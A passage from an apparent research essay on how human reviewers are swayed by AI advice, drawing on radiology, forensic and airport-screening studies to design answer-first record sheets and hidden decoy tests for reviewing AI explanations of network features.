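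Some of this difference could come from how easy the errors were to spot rather than from attitudes towards AI. Most of the corrections involved the AI's false alarms, some of which were easy to dismiss. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. A radiologist is much less likely to mistake a large benign deposit for cancer. The analysis took account of whether the first reading was correct, but that doesn't capture how obvious a wrong reading was.

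The second readers' scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and in all 13 cases the first reader was the AI. Overall accuracy was lower with the AI first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the extra corrections didn't make up for the AI's many false alarms.

Telling second readers whether the first reader was a human or an AI seemed to help. They corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew and in 13.6% when they didn't. These are shares of all readings, including the many with no error to correct. The abstract presents the increase as an effect of learning that the first reader was an AI, but the reported test statistic fits two groups of 440 readings. Together these make up all 880 readings, so they include those with human first readers. Disclosure also made the final decisions more accurate, so the second readers weren't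 just overturning more first readings.

Before starting, the second readers had received a summary of the AI's performance and common failures, so when they knew a mark came from the AI, they knew which mistakes to expect. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had instead first seen ten correct suggestions, which may be why the two groups behaved so differently. Reviewers of AI explanations could get a similar briefing, for instance that explanations based only on a feature's strongest activations tend to be too narrow. Such a briefing would be less useful if reviewers didn't know which explanations came from the AI, which is another reason to hide the source only when comparing methods.

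However, Sossavi and colleagues' results don't rule out anchoring. The second readers did not correct 233 of 446 errors, and because they never read the cases alone, nobody knows how many of those errors they would have made anyway.

### Explanations that argue for an answer

AI explanations of network components are fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than the categories, scores or image marks that medical AI mostly offers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how prose affects people who can't easily check an answer. They gave high school graduates eight problems each from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

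Each of five groups had 25 participants and saw something different alongside the answers:

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

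Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning text persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but it raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong answers, and the full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided explanation did.

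The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group given no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided arguments and 40.9% for two-sided ones. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this result and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge of the subject matter.

The two-sided version still looks best if accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, since it had the lowest rate of wrong answers accepted. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments. The difference between one-sided and two-sided arguments on wrong answers is 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3 to 25 if the judgments were independent. A larger experiment could easily change the ranking.

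The idea is easy enough to try in explanation review. A second language model could write the best case against "quantities in cooking recipes", pointing the reviewer to the drill bit and the unmarked 200 grams. Unlike the participants, the reviewer could check the objections against the passages, which should make weak ones less harmful. The reviewer would still start from material an AI had selected, so this wouldn't replace judging before seeing the AI's answer.

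Participants who said they knew an answer immediately had to give it before seeing the AI's. When the AI's answers came with no explanation, these participants judged them correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for everyone else. They presumably did better mainly because they knew the material, and there were few such cases.

### Error rates far above those in practice

The AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases in the experiments by Dratsch and colleagues and by Pesapane and colleagues, 47% in Taib and colleagues' and 50% in Palod and colleagues'. In screening, if six women in every 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses 15% of the cancers, it misses about one per 1,000 women. Taib and colleagues' test set had 14 missed cancers in 60 cases, or 233 per 1,000. An experiment at the screening rate would need well over 10,000 mammograms to include 14 missed cancers, so test sets have to include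 a higher proportion of them.

The rate at which readers follow wrong suggestions counts only the cases where the AI is wrong, so a higher AI error rate doesn't automatically change it, though it does change the total harm. In the radiography study, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. If those effects stayed the same at every error rate, feedback would help on balance whenever the AI was right more than about 26% of the time, since 4.8/(13.4 + 4.8) is about 0.26. For the students, the threshold would be about 42%.

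The effects probably don't stay the same. Readers who keep noticing errors should become more suspicious, so a study with many errors could underestimate how often people follow a system that is nearly always right. Readers who don't notice the errors won't become more suspicious, and a run of correct suggestions at the start makes readers less suspicious. The effects also depend on how obvious the errors are. It is therefore hard to say whether the published rates are too high or too low for ordinary practice.

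Test sets also contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, which can make readers more vigilant. When the results are reweighted to a realistic cancer rate, Sossavi and colleagues' readers would have recalled 20.8% of women with the AI reading first. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports an early recall rate of 2.2% with AI support in MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial. Some of the difference has other causes. For example, Sossavi and colleagues' readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and their AI raised many false alarms. Even so, readers who recall nearly ten times as many women are applying a very different standard. Airport screeners have the opposite problem, because they rarely encounter a real weapon.

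MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists, found a clear benefit from AI. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Sánchez calls the evidence that wrong suggestions mislead readers only a "signal", because it comes from simulations and other limited study designs.

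The trial and the experiments are compatible because MASAI measured the net effect of using the system and did not separate out the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. Its radiologists could have followed wrong suggestions as often as those in the experiments did, and AI support would still have had a net benefit if wrong suggestions were rare enough. AI explanations of features are less likely to meet that condition, at least for now, because the 38% failure rate that Parkhamchuk and Payne found for Delphi is higher than the error rate that Dratsch and colleagues planted.

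## Veterinary radiologists who recorded findings before seeing the AI's

A fair test of judging first needs two similar groups doing the same task, one that sees the AI's answer at once and one that sees it only after giving its own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues ran such a test in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist marked 33 possible findings as present or absent on each of the same 40 dog X-rays, or 1,320 answers in all.

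Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then change their answers. The AI gave every finding a confidence score, and the software put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's output.

The answer key came from 10 to 13 other radiologists who had read each X-ray independently. A finding counted as present if at least half of them had reported it. The researchers favoured X-rays on which these radiologists had disagreed, so the key is doubtful for many findings.

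### Less influence from good and bad advice

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| X-rays on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

On the clearest findings, where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, those who answered before seeing the AI's output were four points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. If those effects held generally, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, so it made sense to show its output at once. Parkhamchuk and Payne's 38% failure rate for Delphi's explanations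 is just above that threshold, so answering first would help slightly there.

That calculation is only an illustration, because the study was too small to measure the effects well. The 95% confidence interval for the four-point gain is about −5 to +13 points. Fogliato and colleagues estimated beforehand that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in how often the two groups agreed with the AI. They also treated p-values below 0.1 as significant, a lenient threshold.

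The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% threshold. Findings that scored 55 to 59% should look much like those that scored 60 to 65%, but only the higher-scoring ones had a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once marked 20% of the lower-scoring findings as present and 48% of the higher-scoring ones, a gap of 28 points. Among radiologists who answered first, the gap was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. They had given nearly all of their final answers before any triangle appeared, so most of their gap must reflect real differences between the findings. The triangle probably accounts for the other 13 points among those who saw the output at once.

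The effect appeared mainly in less serious findings. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately accepted 76% of the non-critical findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own findings first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps people look harder when a mistake could kill the animal, though the researchers ran this analysis only after seeing the main results. Reviewers of AI explanations seldom have a comparable reason to treat one feature as urgent.

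Seeing the AI's output from the start also made the radiologists agree more with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55, compared with 0.49 for those who recorded their findings first. Accuracy barely differed, so some of the extra agreement probably came from seeing the same advice.

Answering first didn't seem to take longer. The median times per X-ray were 152 and 139 seconds, and the group that answered first probably had the shorter median, though the paper's wording leaves some doubt. The average times were 189 and 191 seconds. With so few people, the true averages could differ by more than a minute in either direction.

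### Good advice that went unused

The radiologists who answered first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. In 65 of the 70 cases, they switched to the AI's answer.

These radiologists changed too few of their findings, judging by the answer key. The AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists on 90%, and they still disagreed on 11% after the radiologists made their changes. Each finding was a yes-or-no question, so one side was right in every disagreement. The AI must therefore have been right and the radiologist wrong on about 7.5% of all findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%, which means the AI was right in roughly two of every three remaining disagreements.

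However, the AI's lead came entirely from raising fewer false alarms. It missed 18% of the findings that were present, while these radiologists missed 17%. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a person who marked everything as absent would have scored 93%. Some of the radiologists' false alarms may have been real but subtle findings that fewer than half of the original readers had noticed.

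When the radiologists did change their findings, they added 47 that the AI had flagged and removed only 18 that it hadn't. Removals were more useful, because false alarms were what made the radiologists less accurate than the AI.

Radiologists who answered first also took less notice of the AI's disagreement. When they reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who had seen its output from the start. They also rated the AI's help with speed lower, at 2.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.2. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reconsidering a finished judgment takes effort, which makes late advice easy to ignore.

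### Cognitive forcing and provisional predictions

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgments so that people think more carefully. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, and other examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

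Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they had to click a button to get it.

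When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. Forcing raised this to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference, with 57% correct compared with 56% when people saw the suggestion immediately. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. As with the veterinary radiologists, people who were protected from some of the AI's errors also lost some of its good advice.

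These results combine the three designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, so they can't show how much answering first helped by itself. If the people who answered first were typical, many of them abandoned a correct answer, since about 49% would have picked the right ingredient on their own but only 27% ended up with it.

Answering first worked better in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), in which online participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release or whether borrowers would default. The researchers compared several ways of presenting an algorithm's prediction, and people predicted best in both tasks when they gave their own estimate first. But no arrangement enabled people to judge how accurate the algorithm was or to adjust their reliance on it to match its accuracy.

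Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, repeated the defendant task. They scored each prediction as

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise. People working alone averaged 0.719, people who answered first and then saw the algorithm's prediction averaged 0.770, and the algorithm averaged 0.802. Answering first therefore captured (0.770 − 0.719)/(0.802 − 0.719), or about 61%, of the improvement available from simply copying the algorithm.

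The participants accepted about 31% of the advice when they received it every time. Noti and Chen then trained a second program to show the advice only when it seemed likely to improve a person's first estimate, and acceptance rose to 74%. Most of that rise may have come from receiving advice less often, because people who received it on randomly chosen cases accepted 68%. But choosing the cases well improved the predictions, which scored 0.781 on average, compared with 0.755 for random cases. A reviewer can't approve an AI explanation without reading it, so this method would suit a different job, such as offering AI suggestions to people who are writing their own explanations.

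More recently, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested the order of information without asking anyone to commit to an initial answer. People saw an anchoring number either before or after the background information for an estimate. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a smaller ratio means a stronger pull. The average ratio was 0.51 with the anchor first and 0.68 with the information first. With an anchor of 100 and a true value of 200, these ratios would correspond to estimates of 151 and 168. The paper gives an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages and spreads imply about 0.8, so the figure needs checking. The direction of the effect supports showing reviewers the evidence before the AI's answer, whether or not they write anything down.

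### Why people changed so few answers in one study and so many in another

The veterinary radiologists changed about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with the AI, whereas the breast radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment abandoned about a third of their first readings for a wrong suggestion. The veterinary rate also includes disagreements where the AI was right, but correct advice should make people change more answers, so this difference probably doesn't explain the gap.

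The form of the answer is a more likely cause. The veterinary radiologists had about four disagreements to reconsider on each X-ray, scattered through a list of 33, and each change meant reversing a yes or a no. The breast radiologists had only one rating to reconsider and could match the suggestion by moving their rating one category. People also readily revise an answer when they can move it part of the way toward a suggestion. When Aubreville's pathology experts revised their percentage estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.41, compared with 0.57 for their own first estimate. Under time pressure the weights were nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.50.

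The AI's reliability may matter too. Nearly half of the veterinary AI's flags were wrong according to the answer key, and the radiologists may have learned to dismiss them. The two groups differed in how often they found the AI useful, and the gap grew from less than 10 percentage points on the first five X-rays to about 30 on the last five, as one would expect if those who answered first were losing patience with it. By contrast, 70% of the suggestions in the mammography experiment were unaltered.

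Confidence also affects how often people switch, but it probably can't explain a rate as low as 5%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer to a reasoning puzzle differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and still did so 36% of the time when they were most confident. The analysis was exploratory and included only 27 people.

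A low rate of revision does not seem typical of people who answer first. Noti and Chen found that, in Green and Chen's data, people whose first estimate was better than the algorithm's made it worse 32% of the time after seeing the algorithm's. Reviewing explanations is probably closer to the tasks with high revision rates, because the reviewer has one hypothesis per feature and can easily borrow part of the AI's wording. An organiser should therefore expect reviewers to make many changes after opening the AI explanation, and needs a rule for handling them.

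### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have developed such rules, partly in response to an error in the investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The first examiner marked seven points on the print before the comparison, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print better once it was in view, as Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) recount in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*.

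*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed giving DNA analysts information in a fixed order. The analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample without seeing anyone's reference profile, and writes down which genetic variants would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profiles of people whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim, and sees the suspects' profiles last. Because the grounds for exclusion are already written down, the analyst can't quietly loosen them to fit a suspect.

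Critics wanted more evidence. Jeffrey Wells replied that nobody knew how common this bias was in DNA analysis, so a laboratory that adopted the procedure wouldn't know whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum pointed out that several of the supporting studies had tested students rather than qualified examiners. Krane and colleagues agreed that the field needed more research but thought it unwise to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to it.

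Ulery and colleagues later measured how much fingerprint examiners change their first analysis. They gave 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints each, using software that hid the comparison print until the examiner had marked up the crime-scene print. Examiners then added or deleted points in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match. Only one of these matches was false, so changes are normal in correct work too. In the false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching points after seeing the comparison print, which is suggestive but only a single case. The claim that erroneous identifications "often" contain such revisions, in the US National Institute of Justice's abstract of *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), is therefore an overstatement of the result.

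The original procedure allowed any change that the analyst documented. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because a written record of a biased change doesn't make the change less biased. They suggested three possible limits:

- The laboratory could cap the number of changes.
- Examiners could add to their first analysis but not delete from it.
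- Examiners could rate their confidence before seeing the reference material. They could then revise tentative judgments fairly freely, while a change to a confident one would need a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory could forbid it.

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns the ordering into a worksheet. Users rate each piece of information from 1 to 5 for how strongly it could bias the examiner, how open it is to interpretation and how irrelevant it is to the task. The examiner sees highly rated information late or not at all. For example, the similarity ranking from a fingerprint database gets 4, 4 and 3, so a colleague shuffles the candidate prints and the examiner compares them before seeing the ranking. The examiner then documents and justifies any changes made after seeing it.

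In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people judged faces to be more alike when they believed software had scored them as similar, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. An AI explanation's detection score could bias a reviewer in the same way, which is a good reason to withhold it.

### A record sheet for one feature

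Forensic rules need some changes before they suit explanation review. A second fingerprint examiner doesn't need to know the first one's opinion, but a reviewer has to read the AI explanation to judge it, and that explanation may be better than the reviewer's own hypothesis. A cap on changes would make the reviewer ignore some good explanations, and a ban on deletions would force anyone whose first hypothesis was "recipes" to keep it. The confidence rule suits explanation review better than either of these limits.

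Here is how a sheet might look for the imaginary feature that responds to fractions:

| Step | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passages with the activating words in bold | Two numbers joined by a slash. Confidence 3 out of 5. Wrong if the feature activates on whole numbers. |
| 2 | AI explanation: "quantities in cooking recipes" | Disagree. It doesn't fit the drill bit, the vote or the unmarked 200 grams. But does the number have to be a quantity? |
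| 3 | Results for new passages | Off for "due on 3/4" and "open 24/7". On for "3/4 of the voters". |
| 4 | Nothing new | Changed to "fractions that express an amount". Confidence 4. Reason: the results for the date and "24/7". |
| 5 | Automatic score of the AI explanation: 0.875 | No change. AI explanation rejected. |

The software should save each entry before revealing the next item, and later entries should never overwrite earlier ones. In this example, the AI's false explanation helped the reviewer, because the word "quantities" prompted a test that improved the reviewer's own hypothesis. A rule that kept out the AI's ideas altogether would have prevented this improvement.

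A reviewer who changes an entry should cite a passage or a test result as the reason, not just say that the AI's version sounds better. New passages are better evidence than old ones because a reviewer can reinterpret the old ones, much as the examiner did with the print in the Mayfield case. If the reviewer gave the first entry a confidence of 5, a second reviewer could judge the old and new hypotheses on fresh passages without knowing which was which.

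Reviewers should also give a reason when they keep their own hypothesis over the AI's. Forensic procedures focus on changed judgments because they are designed mainly to prevent bias from the reference material. The veterinary radiologists had the opposite problem, often spending little time on the AI's output once they had recorded their own findings. If reviewers had to name a passage that the AI's explanation doesn't fit, it would be harder for them to dismiss a good explanation at a glance.

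If the batch includes both decoys and explanations that the organiser has good evidence are true, the organiser can also use the sheets to check whether reviewers change their minds when they should. Suppose a reviewer's first hypothesis is right for 40 features with decoys, and the reviewer switches to the decoy for eight. For another 40 features, the first hypothesis is wrong and the AI's explanation is true, and the reviewer adopts it for 24. The reviewer has then abandoned a correct hypothesis in 20% of the first group and failed to adopt a true explanation in 40% of the second. A single revision rate, such as the veterinary radiologists' 5%, would not distinguish between these two errors.

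## Hidden test cases in airport screening and crime laboratories

Most participants in the experiments described so far knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more careful than usual. Airports and a few crime laboratories avoid this problem by hiding tests in ordinary work. Their staff know that tests happen but not which items are tests. Decoy explanations in a reviewer's everyday queue would work the same way, and the airports and laboratories have years of experience with what goes wrong.

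### Fictional weapons in real bags

Many airports use threat image projection, software that merges a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item with the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener examines the combined image as usual and presses a button if they suspect a threat. A message then immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the fictional item disappears and the screener has to examine the bag again, because it may also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener who doesn't respond in time gets a message about the missed image. The system logs every hit and miss.

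These logs affect screeners' jobs. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether the scores are good enough for these uses. They analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags.

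The researchers split each screener's images into two random halves and checked whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. From this they calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. The usual advice is to require a reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals. On average, a screener had to see 125 images in half a year for the scores to reach 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9.

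The number needed for 0.7 roughly doubled over the four years, from 93 to 189, even though the scores had become more precise. Screeners were finding more of the images, so their scores differed less from one another, which made it harder to rank them. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise some of the roughly 2,000 stored images, of which the airport replaced at least a tenth each year. An organiser who reuses decoy explanations would have the same difficulty.

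The scores partly reflect how well screeners detect real items. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had about 46% higher odds of finding it. Starting from 79%, that would raise the detection rate to about 85%. But screeners found a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so a screener who scores 90% will probably miss more than one real weapon in ten.

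The score also leaves out false alarms. Screeners reject many bags for legitimate reasons, such as a large bottle of water, and the system can't distinguish these rejections from mistakes. A screener who rejected every bag would therefore get an excellent score.

### Images that look wrong

Projected images may be easier to find than real weapons partly because some of them look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and found 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was in an implausible place, such as on top of a small purse.

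Of the images of loose items in trays, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags. One remedy is to put more of the fictional weapons in bags, but Riz à Porta and colleagues warn against putting all of them there, because screeners might then pay less attention to trays. Similarly, if an organiser planted decoys only on features with messy evidence, where a false explanation is easier to disguise, reviewers could learn to check less carefully when the evidence looked clean.

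The screeners' judgments of realism also depended on how they were asked. They first gave a general impression of each image and judged 14% to be artificial. When they then considered specific flaws, they found artifacts in 24%. The specific questions may have drawn their attention to real flaws or encouraged fault-finding. Either way, asking reviewers "did anything look odd?" is probably not enough to find out whether decoys are recognisable.

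### The prevalence effect

Airports also use projected images because real weapons are rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew attention to it with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

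When targets are rare, the main change seems to be that people want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's willingness to report a target fell by an average of 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. The less precise studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

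Some of this caution is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer finds a mismatch that is ten times as likely when an explanation is false as when it is true. If half the explanations in the batch are false, the mismatch raises the probability that this one is false to about 91%. If only 2% are false, the probability rises to about 17%. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should reject the explanation in the first batch and accept it in the second. But accepting it is the wrong policy if missing a false explanation does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

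Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single test session.

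In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) made a similar comparison using 758 old screening mammograms, half from women with cancer. Three radiologists reread the mammograms without knowing the proportion, and the researchers compared these new decisions with those from the original screening. The figures below are for reading without AI.

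| Study | Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Clinic, about 1% cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Evans and colleagues | Test session, 50% cancer | 12% | 27% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Original screening | 39% | 2% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Test session, 50% cancer | 19% | 33% |

In both studies, radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the test session. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, they found 75 more cancers but also recalled 118 more healthy women. The gap between the share of cancers they caught and the share of healthy women they recalled shrank from about 60 percentage points to 48, so they hadn't become better at telling women with cancer from healthy women.

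Neither comparison isolates the effect of prevalence. A test session also differs from a clinic in other ways, most obviously in that no patient is waiting for the result. In the second study, the original screeners were also different people, and they could see each woman's biopsy history and reported symptoms. But seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in Evans and colleagues' clinic were found by all six readers in the test session, so those cancers were clearly visible to someone expecting them.

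The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. The cause is also disputed. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's attention drifts when they seldom find anything.

### How planting decoys changes the catch rate

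An organiser who plants many false explanations in a test batch is likely to overestimate what share of them the same reviewers catch in ordinary work. Suppose reviewers perform like the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study, catching 88% of false items when half the batch is false and 70% when few items are. If 50 of the next 1,000 explanations are false, the organiser will expect reviewers to miss six, but they will miss 15.

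This problem is smaller if the decoys stay in the everyday queue. Extra vigilance is then a real benefit, and the measured catch rate applies to normal working conditions until the organiser removes the decoys.

AI explanations are also wrong much more often than passengers carry weapons. With a failure rate like the 38% that Parkhamchuk and Payne found for Delphi, reviewers would have little reason to think that errors are rare. But particular kinds of error could be rare, and people seem to respond to the frequency of each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

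Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, controlled for this by using letters. Students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target. When all the extra targets were the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. In a version with eye tracking, students more often looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often.

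If most planted explanations are too broad, such as "numbers" for a feature that responds only to fractions, reviewers may get better at spotting that fault and no better at spotting others. The catch rate for planted explanations would then rise without a similar improvement on most real errors. It would help to vary the faults and report a separate catch rate for each kind.

Evidence is mixed on whether planted items make people better at the job. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier team tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Measuring how often reviewers miss errors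 is therefore a better reason to plant items than keeping reviewers alert is.

### Mock cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center hides complete test cases among its analysts' real criminal cases. Accredited crime laboratories must give their analysts proficiency tests, but analysts can usually recognise these from the packaging and paperwork. In a 1977 national study, laboratories made more errors on disguised test samples than on declared ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites this result and describes the center's use of hidden test cases.

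For a mock drink-driving case, a quality team that is separate from the analysts buys blood with a known alcohol concentration. The team removes the supplier's label and puts the tubes in a standard police kit. It gets a false name from a website and a case number from the police records system, and fills in the forms. It then delivers the kit to the police property room, where it joins the real evidence. For most other kinds of evidence, a police officer has to request the analysis, so several officers allow the team to send requests in their names. The team tells the officer about each request in case an analyst calls with a question.

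From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the team submitted 973 mock cases, and analysts completed 901 of them. The analysts knew they were being tested in 40 of the completed cases. They recognised 51 of the other 861, or about 6%, as mock cases. By 2018 the team was aiming for mock cases to make up 5% of each section's monthly work.

Small details revealed that the cases were tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the team began writing with their non-dominant hands. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical results. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar", and she was right, although she had never examined that gun. Some of the 51 may therefore have been lucky guesses.

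Analysts receive a Starbucks gift card for identifying a mock case and pay $1 if they mistake a real case for a mock one. They also have to explain why they suspected the case, and the team uses their reasons to make later mock cases more convincing. Rewarding analysts for reporting tests is sensible, because an analyst who spots one and says nothing can give it special care. But Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts much more aware of the programme, and people who are looking for tests aren't working quite as they normally would.

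### Errors and inconclusive answers

Hundl and colleagues count all 901 completed cases as satisfactory and trace the unexpected laboratory results to the quality team's own mistakes. In one case, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a supposedly pure cocaine sample that the team had contaminated. When a reviewer accepts a decoy, the organiser should likewise check that the decoy is really false.

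Analysts made mistakes in handling the cases. One only partly captured the text messages on a phone. In another case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and the drug analysis then made that work impossible. The laboratory changed its procedures after both mistakes. It seems generous to call the second case satisfactory, since the police would not have received everything they asked for.

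The definition of an error matters even more for firearms. Examiners compare bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun, and they can answer "inconclusive". Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 mock cases, which included 529 comparisons where the same-gun or different-gun answer was known:

| Examiners' conclusion | Same gun | Different guns |
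|---|---|---|
| Correct | 267 | 37 |
| Inconclusive | 119 | 106 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

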